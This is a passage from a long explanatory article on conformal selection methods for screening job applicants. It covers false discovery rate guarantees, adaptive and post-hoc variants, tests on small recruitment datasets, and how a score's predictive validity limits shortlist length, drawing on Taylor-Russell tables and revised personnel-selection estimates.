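Suppose 50 people apply to a small employer that has records of 49 past applicants and sets q at 0.1. The smallest shortlist the method can produce, other than an empty one, is 50 ÷ (0.1 × (49 + 1)), or ten people. If one applicant outscores everyone in the record and the other 49 are mediocre, the shortlist is empty, however high her score. The record is too short to show that unqualified people reach her score less often than one time in 50. In a pool of 50, that rate would produce one unqualified person on average, which the cap allows only on a shortlist of ten or more. To shortlist one person alone, the employer would need records of 499 past applicants.

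The randomized version of the method has no minimum, but if nobody else comes close, the outstanding applicant has only a 10% chance of reaching the shortlist. The employer could also collect more records, raise q before the round starts, or have a recruiter read the top few applications regardless of the result. The guarantee doesn't cover anyone the recruiter adds this way.

A target can also be too lenient to be useful, since the method shortlists everyone when q is above the unqualified share of the record. Suppose 850 of 1,000 past applicants were qualified and the employer sets q at 0.2. Even the lowest-scoring new applicant has a p-value of at most 151 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.15. The limit in the last row of the Benjamini-Hochberg table is q, so the whole pool passes and the employer saves no interviews.

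When few applicants are qualified, a very small q may be too demanding. As a rule of thumb, Jin and Candès suggest choosing a q moderately above the base rate. With a base rate of 10%, that might be 0.15. The rule would fail in a pool where half of the applicants are qualified, because selecting everyone would meet any q above 0.5.

### Changes after seeing the shortlist

Recruiters rarely take a computed shortlist as final. They drop people who seem likely to decline an offer, or ask for a longer list when they have interview slots left, and either change can break the guarantee.

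Suppose a shortlist of 20 includes two unqualified people, so its FDP is 10%. If a recruiter drops ten names at random, the FDP stays at 10% on average. If she instead drops the ten people with the best prospects elsewhere, and all of them are qualified, two of the remaining ten are unqualified and the FDP doubles to 20%. Dropping another five qualified people raises it to 40%.

Keeping only the highest scorers is usually safer, but the guarantee does not cover that either. In the ten-applicant example, the shortlist of six had an estimated FDP of 17%. The estimate for the top scorer alone is 0.05 × 10 ÷ 1, or 50%. She is probably more likely to be qualified than the person in sixth place, but 19 past applicants are too few to establish that.

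An employer that tries several values of q can exceed the error rate it reports. Suppose it starts with q at 0.1 and moves to 0.2 whenever the first shortlist is empty. Errors on the shortlists at 0.1 can add up to 0.1 to the overall FDR, and errors on those at 0.2 can add up to another 0.2, so the FDR is only guaranteed to be at most 0.3, although the employer would report 0.2. If the score is worthless and 90% of the pool is unqualified, an employer that keeps raising q until some names appear will get shortlists that are 90% unqualified on average, whatever the final q.

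*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* tested this habit on the drug data. A hypothetical analyst started with q at 0.05 and raised it in steps of 0.05 until the selection contained at least 5% of the candidates. The final q was lower than the true FDP, while the simulated bound stayed above it.

### Screening from the bottom up

Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACS* that ordinary conformal selection requires an employer to fix almost everything in advance, including how the past data are split, the model and the function V. Their alternative, adaptive conformal selection (ACS), lets an analyst change the ranking during selection.

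ACS puts past and new applicants in one line and removes them one at a time, starting with the least promising. After each removal it estimates the FDP of the new applicants who are still in the line:

estimated FDP = m ÷ (n + 1) × (1 + unqualified past applicants left) ÷ (new applicants left)

It stops as soon as the estimate is at most q, and the new applicants who are left form the shortlist.

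With a fixed ranking, this procedure gives the same result as ordinary conformal selection. In the ten-applicant example, with q at 0.2, it reaches a point where seven new applicants remain, the lowest scoring 0.60, along with two unqualified past applicants, who scored 0.81 and 0.62. The estimate is then 10 ÷ 20 × 3 ÷ 7, or 21%, which is above q, so the procedure continues. It removes the new applicant with 0.60, which raises the estimate to 25%, and then the past applicant with 0.62, which lowers it to 17%. The procedure then stops with the same six people as before.

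The difference is that the analyst may choose whom to remove next, using what the earlier removals revealed. She may see

- the full records of everyone already removed,
- the full records of all qualified past applicants, and
- the applications of everyone still in the line, though not which of the others are new and which are unqualified past applicants.

She also knows how many new applicants and how many unqualified past applicants are left. She can use this information to retrain the model, switch to another one, or start favouring people with unusual backgrounds. If the employer interviews some of the rejected applicants in the meantime, she can use those results too.

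The cap survives because she cannot tell an unqualified new applicant from an unqualified past one. However she chooses, her removals hit the two groups in proportion on average, so the number of unqualified past applicants left remains a fair guide to the number of unqualified new ones. Formally, Gui and colleagues show that the ratio

(unqualified new applicants left) ÷ (1 + unqualified past applicants left)

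is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. Stopping at a moment that depends on the data therefore can't raise its average, and the FDR is at most q.

In hiring, the hard part would be keeping the analyst from knowing which applicants are new. A CV usually shows when it was written, and a recruiter may remember last year's applicants. The employer would have to remove dates and names, or leave the re-ranking to software that has no access to them. ACS also doesn't allow changes after it has stopped, so a recruiter who strikes names off the final list is in the same situation as in the previous examples. Gui and colleagues do mention a separate method that prunes a finished selection for diversity and keeps the cap.

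### Choosing the length of the shortlist afterwards

An employer with a fixed number of interview slots needs to choose how long to make the shortlist, but may not know until late how many unqualified applicants a list of a given length will include. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) proposes post-hoc conformal selection (PH-CS) for this problem. The method produces a series of shortlists, each containing the one before it, and estimates the proportion of unqualified applicants (the FDP) in each. The employer may look at all of them before choosing.

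PH-CS replaces p-values with e-values, for which large numbers are evidence that an applicant is qualified. Each unqualified past applicant gets a value S that rises steeply with the model's score, and each qualified one gets a value close to zero. A new applicant gets the S of an unqualified person with the same score. The e-value is

E = S of the new applicant ÷ average S of the past applicants and this one

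If past and new applicants are exchangeable, an e-value computed with the applicant's real outcome averages exactly 1, so high values are rare. On average, no more than m ÷ E unqualified people can have an e-value of E or higher. Dividing that number by the length of the shortlist gives the estimate:

estimated FDP of the top k applicants = m ÷ (k × e-value of the k-th applicant)

Any estimate above 100% counts as 100%. Zhu and Simeone suggest using S = (s ÷ (1 − s))^γ for unqualified people, where s is the model's score and γ controls how steeply S rises. With γ = 3, the ten-applicant example gives these estimates:

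| Length of the shortlist | Lowest score on it | Estimate from p-values | Estimate from PH-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 50% | 51% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 25% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 17% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 13% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 20% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 17% | 64% |
| 7 | 0.60 | 21% | 100% |

An employer with four interview slots could interview the top four applicants and report 20%. The estimates from p-values are lower, but they carry no guarantee if the employer uses them to choose a row.

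The guarantee of PH-CS is also weaker than a cap on the FDR. Zhu and Simeone prove that the ratio of the true FDP to the estimate is at most 1 on average. Suppose that in half of all rounds the estimate is 10% and the true FDP is 0%, and in the other half the estimate is 50% and the true FDP is 100%. The ratios are 0 and 2, which average 1, so the guarantee holds. But the FDR is 50%, while the average estimate is only 30%. The two figures are close when the estimate varies little from round to round. Zhu and Simeone also prove that, as the numbers of past and new applicants grow, the chance that the true FDP exceeds the estimate by any fixed margin shrinks to zero.

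An experiment on 58,000 sensor readings compared PH-CS with three other ways of choosing afterwards. The task was to select at least 10% of each batch. PH-CS met this minimum in every run, and its estimates were the closest to the true FDP without falling below it on average. The first alternative, reporting the ordinary level of the chosen shortlist, understated the errors. The second, choosing q on one half of the past data and running conformal selection on the other half, was valid but often selected too few. The third, a bound that holds with 90% probability, was valid but loose. On another data set, where the task was to predict whether molecules smell of musk, PH-CS always selected enough while ordinary conformal selection sometimes did not, but the FDP of PH-CS was higher in some batches.

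### Qualified people among the rejected

All of these methods limit the number of unqualified people on the shortlist, but they allow an employer to reject any number of qualified people. On the HIV data, for instance, conformal selection met its 10% target while missing more than 90% of the active compounds.

Jin and Candès suggest reversing the method when the aim is to protect qualified candidates. The employer swaps the two outcomes, so that the procedure selects people to reject. The p-value then becomes

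p = (1 + number of qualified past applicants who scored lower) ÷ (n + 1)

A small p-value means that hardly any qualified people in the record scored as badly as the applicant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the p-values to choose whom to reject, and everyone else goes on to human review. On average, the share of qualified people among the rejected is at most q.

This is not a cap on the share of qualified people who are rejected, which is what matters to a qualified applicant. The table compares the two in pools of 1,000:

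| Qualified people in the pool | People rejected | Qualified people rejected | Share of the rejected who are qualified | Share of the qualified who are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 45 | 5% | 45% |
| 100 | 800 | 10 | 1.25% | 10% |
| 500 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 4% |

In the top row, an employer could truthfully say that 95% of the people it rejected were unqualified, even though it rejected almost half of the qualified applicants. The same 5% error rate among rejected applicants is much less harmful in the bottom row, because qualified people are common there. When only 10% of applicants are qualified, a target of 0.1 doesn't protect them, because an employer can meet it by rejecting everyone.

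An employer can more directly limit the share of qualified people it rejects by comparing new applicants only with qualified past ones. Suppose it has scores for 99 qualified past applicants and rejects anyone who scores below the tenth-lowest. A qualified new applicant is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of rejection is 10%. This rule does not limit how many unqualified people get through.

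### A shortlist with enough qualified people

An employer with five vacancies may care less about the share of unqualified candidates than about having enough good ones to choose from. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) presents a method for this aim. Calibrated Subset Selection (CSS) looks for the shortest shortlist that contains, on average, at least k qualified people, where k is a number the employer chooses.

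Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual pool. An employer who knew each applicant's true probability of being qualified could easily achieve this by adding people from the highest probability down until the probabilities summed to k. But nobody can learn these exact probabilities from data without further assumptions, and Wang and colleagues prove that scores that are right on average are not enough to replace them.

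Their proof uses two types of application, A and B. Everyone of type A is qualified. With k = 5 and pools of 100, 5% of type B are qualified. Suppose a model can't tell the types apart and gives everyone the same score, equal to the overall share of qualified people. The score is perfectly calibrated, meaning it can be read as a probability. But the employer has to treat an all-A pool the same as an all-B pool, even though the first needs a shortlist of five people and the second needs all 100. A shortlist of five would contain only 0.25 qualified people on average in the all-B pool. A shortlist of 100 would be 95 people too long in the all-A pool. Whatever length the employer chooses, it will be wrong by at least 47.5 people in one of the two pools.

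CSS therefore aims for k qualified people on average over all pools from the same source. It works as follows:

1. For each possible cut-off, compute the share of all past applicants who reached it and were qualified.
2. Compute a safety margin, ε = √(ln(2/α) ÷ 2n), where n is the number of past applicants and α is the accepted risk that the record misleads.
3. Choose the highest cut-off at which the share from step 1 is at least k ÷ m + ε.
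4. Shortlist every new applicant who reaches it.

The margin comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart inequality, which limits how far the shares in a sample can differ from the true shares at all cut-offs at once. With probability at least 1 − α, the chosen cut-off yields an average of at least k qualified people per pool. This holds for any score. Wang and colleagues also assume that higher scorers are at least as likely to be qualified, but they need this only to show that the shortlist is close to the shortest possible.

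For the same pool of 1,000 applicants, with 1,000 past applicants, k = 50 and α = 0.1, the margin is 0.039, so the cut-off must let through at least 89 qualified past applicants. The old cut-off of 0.8 let through 90, along with 90 unqualified ones. CSS would therefore choose a cut-off at or just above 0.8 and shortlist up to about 180 people, half of them unqualified. With 10,000 past applicants, the margin falls to 0.012, and the cut-off need only let through about 62 qualified people per thousand.

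With an average of 50 qualified people, some rounds can still have fewer. Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound for a single pool. In this example, the pool contains at least 32 qualified people with a probability of at least 85%. The bound is of little use for small targets. With k = 5 and the same probability, it falls below zero.

Wang and colleagues tested CSS in a simulation with US census data, in which being employed stood in for being qualified. They thinned out the data until about 20% of people were "qualified", trained a simple model on 10,000 people, and drew pools of 100 with k = 5 and α = 0.1. To imitate worse models, they replaced some of the scores with random numbers. They compared CSS with

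- taking the scores as true probabilities,
- correcting the scores first with one of two standard techniques, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, and
- a simpler method with a similar guarantee, which sorts past applicants into score bands.

CSS and the score bands shortlisted enough qualified people in more than the required 90% of runs, but the other methods did not. CSS's shortlists were also shorter than those from the score bands, except when the scores were pure noise. As the scores got worse, CSS kept its guarantee by lengthening the shortlist. With 10,000 past applicants, its formula implies a shortlist of about six people if the score is perfect and about 31 if it is worthless.

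### Whose interests each guarantee serves

The FDR cap serves the employer by limiting interviews with unqualified people. An empty shortlist satisfies the cap, even though it rejects every qualified applicant. CSS also mainly serves the employer, who gets enough candidates to fill the vacancies. In the census simulation, each pool had about 20 qualified people and the target was five, so CSS could reject about 15 qualified people and still meet the target.

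The reversed guarantee is closer to the applicants' interests, but it applies to the rejected as a group and can hold even when the employer rejects nearly half of the qualified applicants. A qualified applicant benefits most from a cap on the share of qualified people who are rejected. The easiest way to meet that cap is to interview everyone, and the employer would have to pay for the extra interviews.

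An employer that wants to avoid both shortlisting unqualified people and rejecting qualified ones needs a score that separates the two groups well. The screen from the first section rejects only one qualified person in ten, but half of its shortlist is unqualified. Raising the cut-off to bring the FDP down to 10% would reject more qualified people. Jin and Candès leave open whether their method can be extended to control a mixture of the two errors.

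## Tests on recruitment data

Researchers have tested conformal selection on hiring data in at least three published experiments, and the cap on the FDR held in all of them. Two used the same 215 records, which come from a class exercise for business students. All three mixed past and new applicants at random, so none tested whether the cap holds when an employer uses one year's applicants to screen the next year's.

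### The 215 students

Jin and Candès used a small public dataset from Kaggle because companies' recruitment data are often confidential. It lists each person's education, work experience, specialisation and gender, and whether they got a job offer. Jin and Candès treated people as qualified if and only if they got an offer.

Each run used 86 people drawn at random to train a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, and 43 others as the new applicants. The remaining 86 were presumably the calibration data. The experiment had 100 runs, with q at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and compared the clipped V, the plain V = y − s(x), and cfBH0, the variant that compares new applicants only with unqualified past ones.

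The average FDP met the target for all three versions. At 0.2 and 0.5, the clipped and plain versions found almost all of the qualified people. cfBH0 found far fewer, and its FDP varied more from run to run.

On the HIV data, the clipped method found only 17% of the active compounds at q = 0.2. Much of the difference comes from the base rate, since 3% of those compounds were active, while 69% of the people in the recruitment data count as qualified. That data, OpenML's *Detailed-Analysis-on-campus-recruitment* (2022), records salary offers for students who found a job. Of the 215 people, 67 have no salary, so the other 148 count as qualified. An employer that shortlisted all 43 new applicants would have an FDP of about 31%.

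The test at q = 0.5 was trivial because q was above the unqualified share of the record. The clipped method shortlists everyone in that case, so it would have found every qualified person even with a random score.

The lower targets did test the score, but not very hard. The 215 records contain 2.2 qualified people for every unqualified one, and an FDP of 0.2 requires odds of 4 to 1, so the score only had to improve the odds 1.8-fold. Employers often start from much worse odds. *Measuring the Popularity of Job Skills in Recruitment Market* (2017) describes 140,757 résumés sent to a Chinese IT company, which rejected about 85% of them without an interview. If everyone else counts as qualified, the base rate is 15%:

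| Target q | Odds the shortlist needs | Improvement needed at a base rate of 69% | Improvement needed at a base rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | None | 5.7-fold |
| 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 1.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 4.1-fold | 51-fold |

The high base rate also explains why cfBH0 did badly. It leaves out the qualified past applicants, who are the majority here. It would need a target of about 0.62 to give the same shortlist as the clipped method does at 0.2.

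The outcome was also fairly easy to predict. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest models, to the same records and reached 83% accuracy. Predicting an offer for everyone would have been right 69% of the time. Screening can be much harder. In the RecruitBench benchmark, Sood tested how well various systems predict which applicants reach an interview. The best scored 0.685 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

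The data record the job placements of 215 students on an "XYZ campus", according to Ben Roshan, who uploaded them while studying for an MBA at Jain University in Bangalore. He says a professor supplied them for practice in data analysis. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls their provenance unclear. There was no single position, although Jin and Candès describe the students as applicants for "the position". The 15 columns include school, degree and MBA marks, but not the employer, job or year. "Qualified" therefore means that some employer made the student an offer, and employers may have been looking for different people.

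### Training and calibrating on the same people

Splitting 215 records three ways leaves few for each purpose. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Zhang, 2025) proposes a way to use every past applicant for both training and calibration.

Ordinary conformal selection keeps the two apart because a model fits its training cases more closely than new ones. If the new applicant had been in the training data as well, past and new applicants would be on an equal footing again. Retraining the model for every new applicant would restore this balance, but it takes a long time. Lee and Zhang instead train the model once, on the past applicants, and calculate a limit τ on how much each person's V could have changed if the new applicant had been included. They then count every close call against the new applicant:

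p = (1 + number of past applicants whose V − τ is below the new applicant's V + τ) ÷ (n + 1)

Each person has a separate τ. The correction is small when no single record can change the model much. For stochastic gradient descent, a training method that adjusts the model slightly after each record, τ grows with the size of the adjustments and the number of passes through the data. The proven limit for neural networks can be so large that Lee and Zhang suggest using the formula for simpler models instead, although they don't prove that it applies to neural networks.

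Lee and Zhang tested their method on the 215 students, with a linear model and the clipped V. They held out 20% of the records as new applicants, set q at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and repeated the test 1,000 times. Their method could use all the other 172 students for calibration, while ordinary conformal selection had to divide them into about 120 for training and 52 for calibration. They reported that their method met all three targets, had higher power than ordinary conformal selection, and gave results that varied less between splits.

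A larger calibration set helps in such a small pool because it allows shorter shortlists. At q = 0.1, increasing the set from 52 to 172 records reduces the shortest non-empty shortlist for 43 applicants from nine people to three, if the correction is small enough to ignore.

The size of the gain in power is uncertain, because Lee and Zhang define power as the number of people shortlisted divided by the number of qualified people. By this definition, unqualified people on the shortlist count as successes, and a method that shortlists everyone has a power of about 145%. Unless the formula is a misprint, some of the gain could come from shortlisting more unqualified people.

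The target of 0.3 was also almost trivial to meet, since only 31% of the students are unqualified. In roughly a quarter of the splits, the 52 calibration records would contain so few unqualified students that ordinary conformal selection shortlists everyone, whatever the score.

### Applicants who arrive one by one

Many employers review applications as they come in and invite good candidates straight away. Rerunning conformal selection after each arrival can then remove someone already invited. Suppose q is 0.1 and the first applicant has a p-value of 0.1. She makes the shortlist because the limit for a pool of one is 0.1. If the second applicant has a p-value of 0.2, the limits become 0.05 and 0.1, neither applicant passes, and the employer would have to withdraw the first invitation.

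In *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025) developed a version of conformal selection that never withdraws an invitation. Applicants who do not pass go on a waiting list and may still be shortlisted later. In the method's name, "reject" means rejecting the hypothesis that someone is unqualified, so a change from accept to reject means the applicant is shortlisted. They report that in a simulation with 500 arrivals, ordinary conformal selection withdrew between 5 and 14 selections on average, depending on the model, while their version withdrew none.

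The ordinary procedure gives each of the m applicants an equal share, 1 ÷ m, of the permitted error. The online version can't do this because nobody knows how many people will apply. It gives the j-th arrival a share γ_j that the employer fixes in advance, and the shares add up to at most 1. After each arrival, the procedure

1. finds the largest number k such that at least k of the applicants so far have a p-value of at most k × q × γ_j, and
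2. shortlists everyone who meets that limit.

A new arrival doesn't change the earlier applicants' p-values or shares, so k can rise but never fall. The limits can therefore only loosen, and nobody who has passed is later rejected. Liu and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most q after any fixed number of arrivals if past and new applicants are exchangeable. The theorem doesn't directly cover an employer that stops once it has filled its vacancies, because the stopping point then depends on the data.

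In their experiments each share is 1% smaller than the one before, starting at 0.01. With q at 0.2, the limits on the p-value are:

| Place in the order of arrival | Limit with 20 people on the shortlist | Limit with 60 people on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 100th | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| 200th | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| 300th | 0.002 | 0.006 |

With 60 people on the shortlist, an applicant with a p-value of 0.03 would pass if they arrived 100th but not if they arrived 200th. Late applicants therefore need stronger evidence than early ones, which an employer might struggle to justify. Making the shares shrink more slowly reduces this difference, but in the simulations it also lowered the power among early applicants.

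The hiring test used 1,500 records from another Kaggle dataset, which Rabie El Kharoua published in 2024. Liu and colleagues used 700 for training and 400 for calibration, and let the other 400 arrive one at a time. They set q at 0.2, used a gradient boosting model and the clipped V, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The FDR was close to 0.2 after 100, 200 and 300 arrivals. After 200 arrivals, the power was about 0.8, compared with about 0.1 for the alternative they tested.

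That alternative was a weak baseline. It shortlists an applicant only if the p-value is at most q × γ_j, a limit that starts at 0.002 and shrinks. With 400 calibration records, the smallest p-value is 1 ÷ 401, or about 0.0025, unless a random number makes it smaller. Even an applicant who outscored every unqualified person in the record would pass only if the random number lowered the p-value enough. The power of 0.8 is more informative than the comparison, but it depends on how predictable the outcome is in this dataset. Liu and colleagues describe the data only as a recruitment dataset, without naming the job or the employer.

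### Why random splits leave the main question open

When a researcher randomly splits one set of records into "past" and "new" groups, the groups are exchangeable by construction, so the theorems already imply that the FDR will be at most q. A clearly higher FDR would most likely come from a programming error.

Averaging over a thousand splits of the 215 students evens out the chance differences between splits, but every split uses the same 67 unqualified students.

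Random splits show how many qualified people a method finds and how much the FDP varies from one shortlist to the next. They are also the right test for an employer that evaluates a random half of its applicants and screens the rest. But Jin and Candès had in mind an employer that compares this year's applicants with last year's. They call this reasonable if the applicant pool is stable over the years. The placement data can't be used to check that, because they have no dates.

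A test across years could check this. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), which studied hiring algorithms rather than conformal selection, trained its models on a firm's applicants from 2016 and 2017 and analysed those from 2018 and 2019. It chose this over a random sample because firms would train a model on old data and apply it to later applicants. For conformal selection, a researcher with four years of records could proceed as follows:

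1. Train the model on the first two years.
2. Use the third year as calibration data.
3. Run conformal selection on the fourth year and compare the FDP with q.
4. Mix the third and fourth years, split them at random into groups of the same sizes, and repeat the selection many times.

If the FDP exceeds q across years but not in the random splits, the applicant pool or the meaning of the outcome has probably changed.

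One such round would prove little, because the FDP also varies by chance. With shortlists of about 100 people, as in the earlier coin-toss example, averaging the FDP over 20 separate jobs or employers, each with its own calibration data, would reduce the standard error to about one percentage point.

The researcher would also need outcomes for every applicant in the fourth year, including those the firm rejected. *Hiring as Exploration* had outcomes only for applicants who got an interview, and trained its models only on those applicants. A test on such records would cover only people a recruiter had already selected.

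### Which data exist

Companies rarely publish their hiring records, which contain sensitive personal details. CDEI, the UK government's former advisory body on data ethics, generated its own hiring data because it found few open datasets. Some of those had quality problems, and others lacked the sensitive information needed to check for bias.

Other researchers have also used artificial data. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) modelled artificial CVs on real ones that people had donated. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) lists several more artificial datasets, including one whose makers deliberately added bias against some candidates. Such data are useful for checking software and comparing methods, but they can't show how much real applicant pools change over time, because their makers introduced any change they contain.

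The survey also covers real data on 855,000 job candidates, but these come from the search results of employment websites and do not show who did well in a job. *AEQUITAS. WP7. USE CASE HR1. DESC. v1.0* describes data from the staffing company Adecco, intended for comparing selection decisions by gender, age and economic background.

A dataset from Akkodis, an engineering and IT consultancy, comes closer to what a test across years needs. Borghesi (2024) released anonymised records of the company's hiring for scientific and technical jobs as *AEQUITAS. WP7. T7.3. Hiring Data For STEM Field. v1.0*. AEQUITAS's *Akkodis Dataset Analysis* describes what appears to be the same data, with 21,277 entries on about 12,000 candidates. Every entry includes the year the candidate was added, so a researcher could separate earlier candidates from later ones.

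The outcome data is much less complete. Feedback from interviews and other steps is missing for about 73% of entries, and more than half of the dataset is people transferred from another database who had not yet sent a CV. Some candidates are marked as hired even though their recorded feedback is negative, for example because the opening had closed. A researcher would have to decide which of these people count as qualified before running any test. The test would also need the year of entry, which AEQUITAS lists among the columns that might be dropped during data cleaning.

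## How the score's predictive power limits the shortlist

Conformal selection doesn't make a score more predictive, so a weak score leads to a short or empty shortlist. An employer can estimate the shortlist's length before collecting calibration data, using a calculation that dates from 1939.

The calculation starts from predictive validity, the correlation between a selection score and later job performance. A validity of 0 means the score and performance are unrelated, and a validity of 1 means the score ranks everyone perfectly.

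### The Taylor-Russell tables

In the 1930s, employment tests usually had validities between 0.2 and 0.5. On a common measure of efficiency, 1 − √(1 − r²), a test with validity r = 0.5 scored only 13%. Taylor and Russell (1939) thought this too pessimistic. In *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, they asked the more practical question of what share of the people selected by a test will be satisfactory.

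The share of selected applicants who will be satisfactory depends on the test's validity, the base rate and the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the employer selects. If half of all applicants would be satisfactory and the employer takes the best 30% on a test with a validity of 0.5, 74% of those selected will be satisfactory, compared with 50% without the test. Conformal selection caps the expected share of unqualified people among those selected, which in this example is the other 26%.

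Taylor and Russell printed tables for many combinations of the three numbers. For an employer that selects the top 10%, they give these shares of unqualified people:

| Base rate | Validity 0 | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.5 | Validity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 16% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 63% | 48% | 31% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 68% | 53% |

In the top row, a test with a validity of 0.3 is still worth using because it cuts the unqualified share from 50% to 29%, but 29% is far above a target of 10%.

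The bottom row has the same base rate as the pool of 1,000 applicants in the first section. The screen in that section passed 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones, which would require a validity of about 0.9. If the validity were 0.4 and the screen selected the top 20% of that pool, 78% of the shortlist would be unqualified.

Taylor and Russell's tables are based on a bivariate normal distribution, in which score and performance each follow a bell curve and average performance rises in a straight line with the score. Taylor and Russell also assume that applicants resemble the employees on whom the employer measured the score's validity. Conformal selection doesn't require bell curves because it sets the cut-off from the data, so the tables are useful for planning but don't replace it.

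### How long a shortlist can be

The same model gives one applicant's chance of being qualified. Put score and performance on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People with a score of s then have an average performance of r × s, and their performance varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). If the base rate is 50%, the pass mark is 0, and

P(qualified | score s) = Φ(r × s ÷ √(1 − r²))

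Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. It reaches 90% at z = 1.28, so an applicant with a 90% chance of being qualified needs a score of

s = 1.28 × √(1 − r²) ÷ r

With a validity of 0.5, the required score is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which about one applicant in 76 reaches. With a validity of 0.3, it is 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, which only about one in 43,000 reaches. If the base rate is 10% instead, the required score is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean even with a validity of 0.5, and fewer than one applicant in a million reaches it.

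The cut-off can be a little lower than these figures because very strong applicants offset weaker ones. At a base rate of 50% and a target of 0.1, an employer whose score has a validity of 0.5 can shortlist about the top 3%. In a pool of 1,000, that is 30 people, of whom 27 are qualified. The other 473 qualified applicants are not shortlisted, so the power is about 5%.

With a score whose validity is 0.3, the employer could shortlist only about one applicant in 17,000. If it ran conformal selection on 1,000 new applicants with records of 1,000 past ones, the shortlist would be empty in roughly four rounds out of five. In the remaining rounds, luck in the calibration data would produce a shortlist of ten or more people, about 20% of them unqualified. The cap would hold on average only because an empty shortlist counts as having 0% unqualified people. A cap of 30% would suit this score better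 because it would allow a shortlist of about 100 people, 71 of them qualified.

Real scores may perform worse than the model among the highest-scoring applicants, and the shortlist has to come from that group when the target is strict. In a hiring experiment described below, a keyword-based résumé score gave the maximum mark to more than 35 applicants in each group. Such a score can't distinguish the best of these applicants from the others, even if it ranks lower-scoring applicants well.

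### What tests, interviews and résumé data predict

For two decades, the standard figures for validity came from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that many of these figures were too high, and lowered them by 0.10 to 0.20 on average. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new estimates side by side. The last column below applies the normal model to the new ones, for an employer that selects the top 10% from a pool with a base rate of 50%:

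| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Unqualified share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 21% |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Biographical data, weighted by past outcomes | 0.35 | 0.38 | 24% |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 29% |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | 37% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 45% |

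None of these methods meets a target of 0.1 at this selection rate. With structured interviews, the best of them, the employer could shortlist only about 7 applicants in 1,000 and still meet the target.

Two rows are especially relevant to résumé screening. Years of experience, which any parser can extract from a CV, barely predict job performance. Biographical data predict it much better when the developer weights each answer by how well it predicted past performance, which is close to what a model trained on old applications does. However, these data come from questionnaires that ask everyone the same questions, while applicants choose what to put on a CV.

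Validities also vary widely around their averages. Sackett and colleagues report that the middle 80% of validities for structured interviews runs from 0.18 to 0.66. The low end for biographical data is 0.26, so a cautious employer might prefer biographical data to structured interviews despite the lower average. An employer can't assume that its own interviews will match the validity in the table.

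Even the revised figures are somewhat too high for conformal selection. They are corrected for errors in supervisors' ratings, so they estimate how well a method predicts true performance, but the cap applies to the outcome in the employer's records, which includes those errors. Sackett and colleagues mostly assumed a reliability of 0.60 for the ratings. Reversing that correction multiplies a validity by √0.60, which lowers the figure for structured interviews from 0.42 to about 0.33.

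### The dispute over range restriction

Most of the revision concerns range restriction. Employers usually have performance data only for the people they hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants. This lowers the correlation between scores and performance. For example, if an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of their scores is about 60% of that in the full pool. A test with a validity of 0.5 among all applicants would then have a validity of about 0.33 among those hired.

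Researchers can reverse this calculation if they know both standard deviations. Most studies report only one, so earlier reviewers took an average correction from the studies that reported both and applied it to the others. Sackett and colleagues objected that predictive and concurrent studies differ. Predictive studies test applicants and follow up those who are hired, often because of their test scores, so the restriction can be severe. Concurrent studies, about 80% of the total, test current employees, whom the employer hired by some other method. The range of scores hardly shrinks unless that method correlates strongly with the test. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation stays at 90% or more of its original value unless the employer hired fewer than one applicant in ten. Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction where they had no sound basis for one.

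Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, replied that missing information about restriction does not mean there was none. They cite older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies found similar validities, which would be surprising if restriction were much stronger in one kind. They add that restriction varies by selection method. For cognitive ability tests, the standard deviation among employees averages around 70% of that among applicants. If this held in every study behind the revised estimate of 0.31, the standard correction would raise that estimate to about 0.42. They would estimate missing applicant standard deviations from national norms, adjusted downwards because the applicants for any one job vary less than the whole workforce.

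Sackett and colleagues agree that researchers should correct for range restriction when they have the necessary data, and that it can matter in concurrent studies. They consider it implausible that most of the studies they reviewed involved both a very strong correlation and very selective hiring.

Later work leans towards lower figures, at least for cognitive ability:

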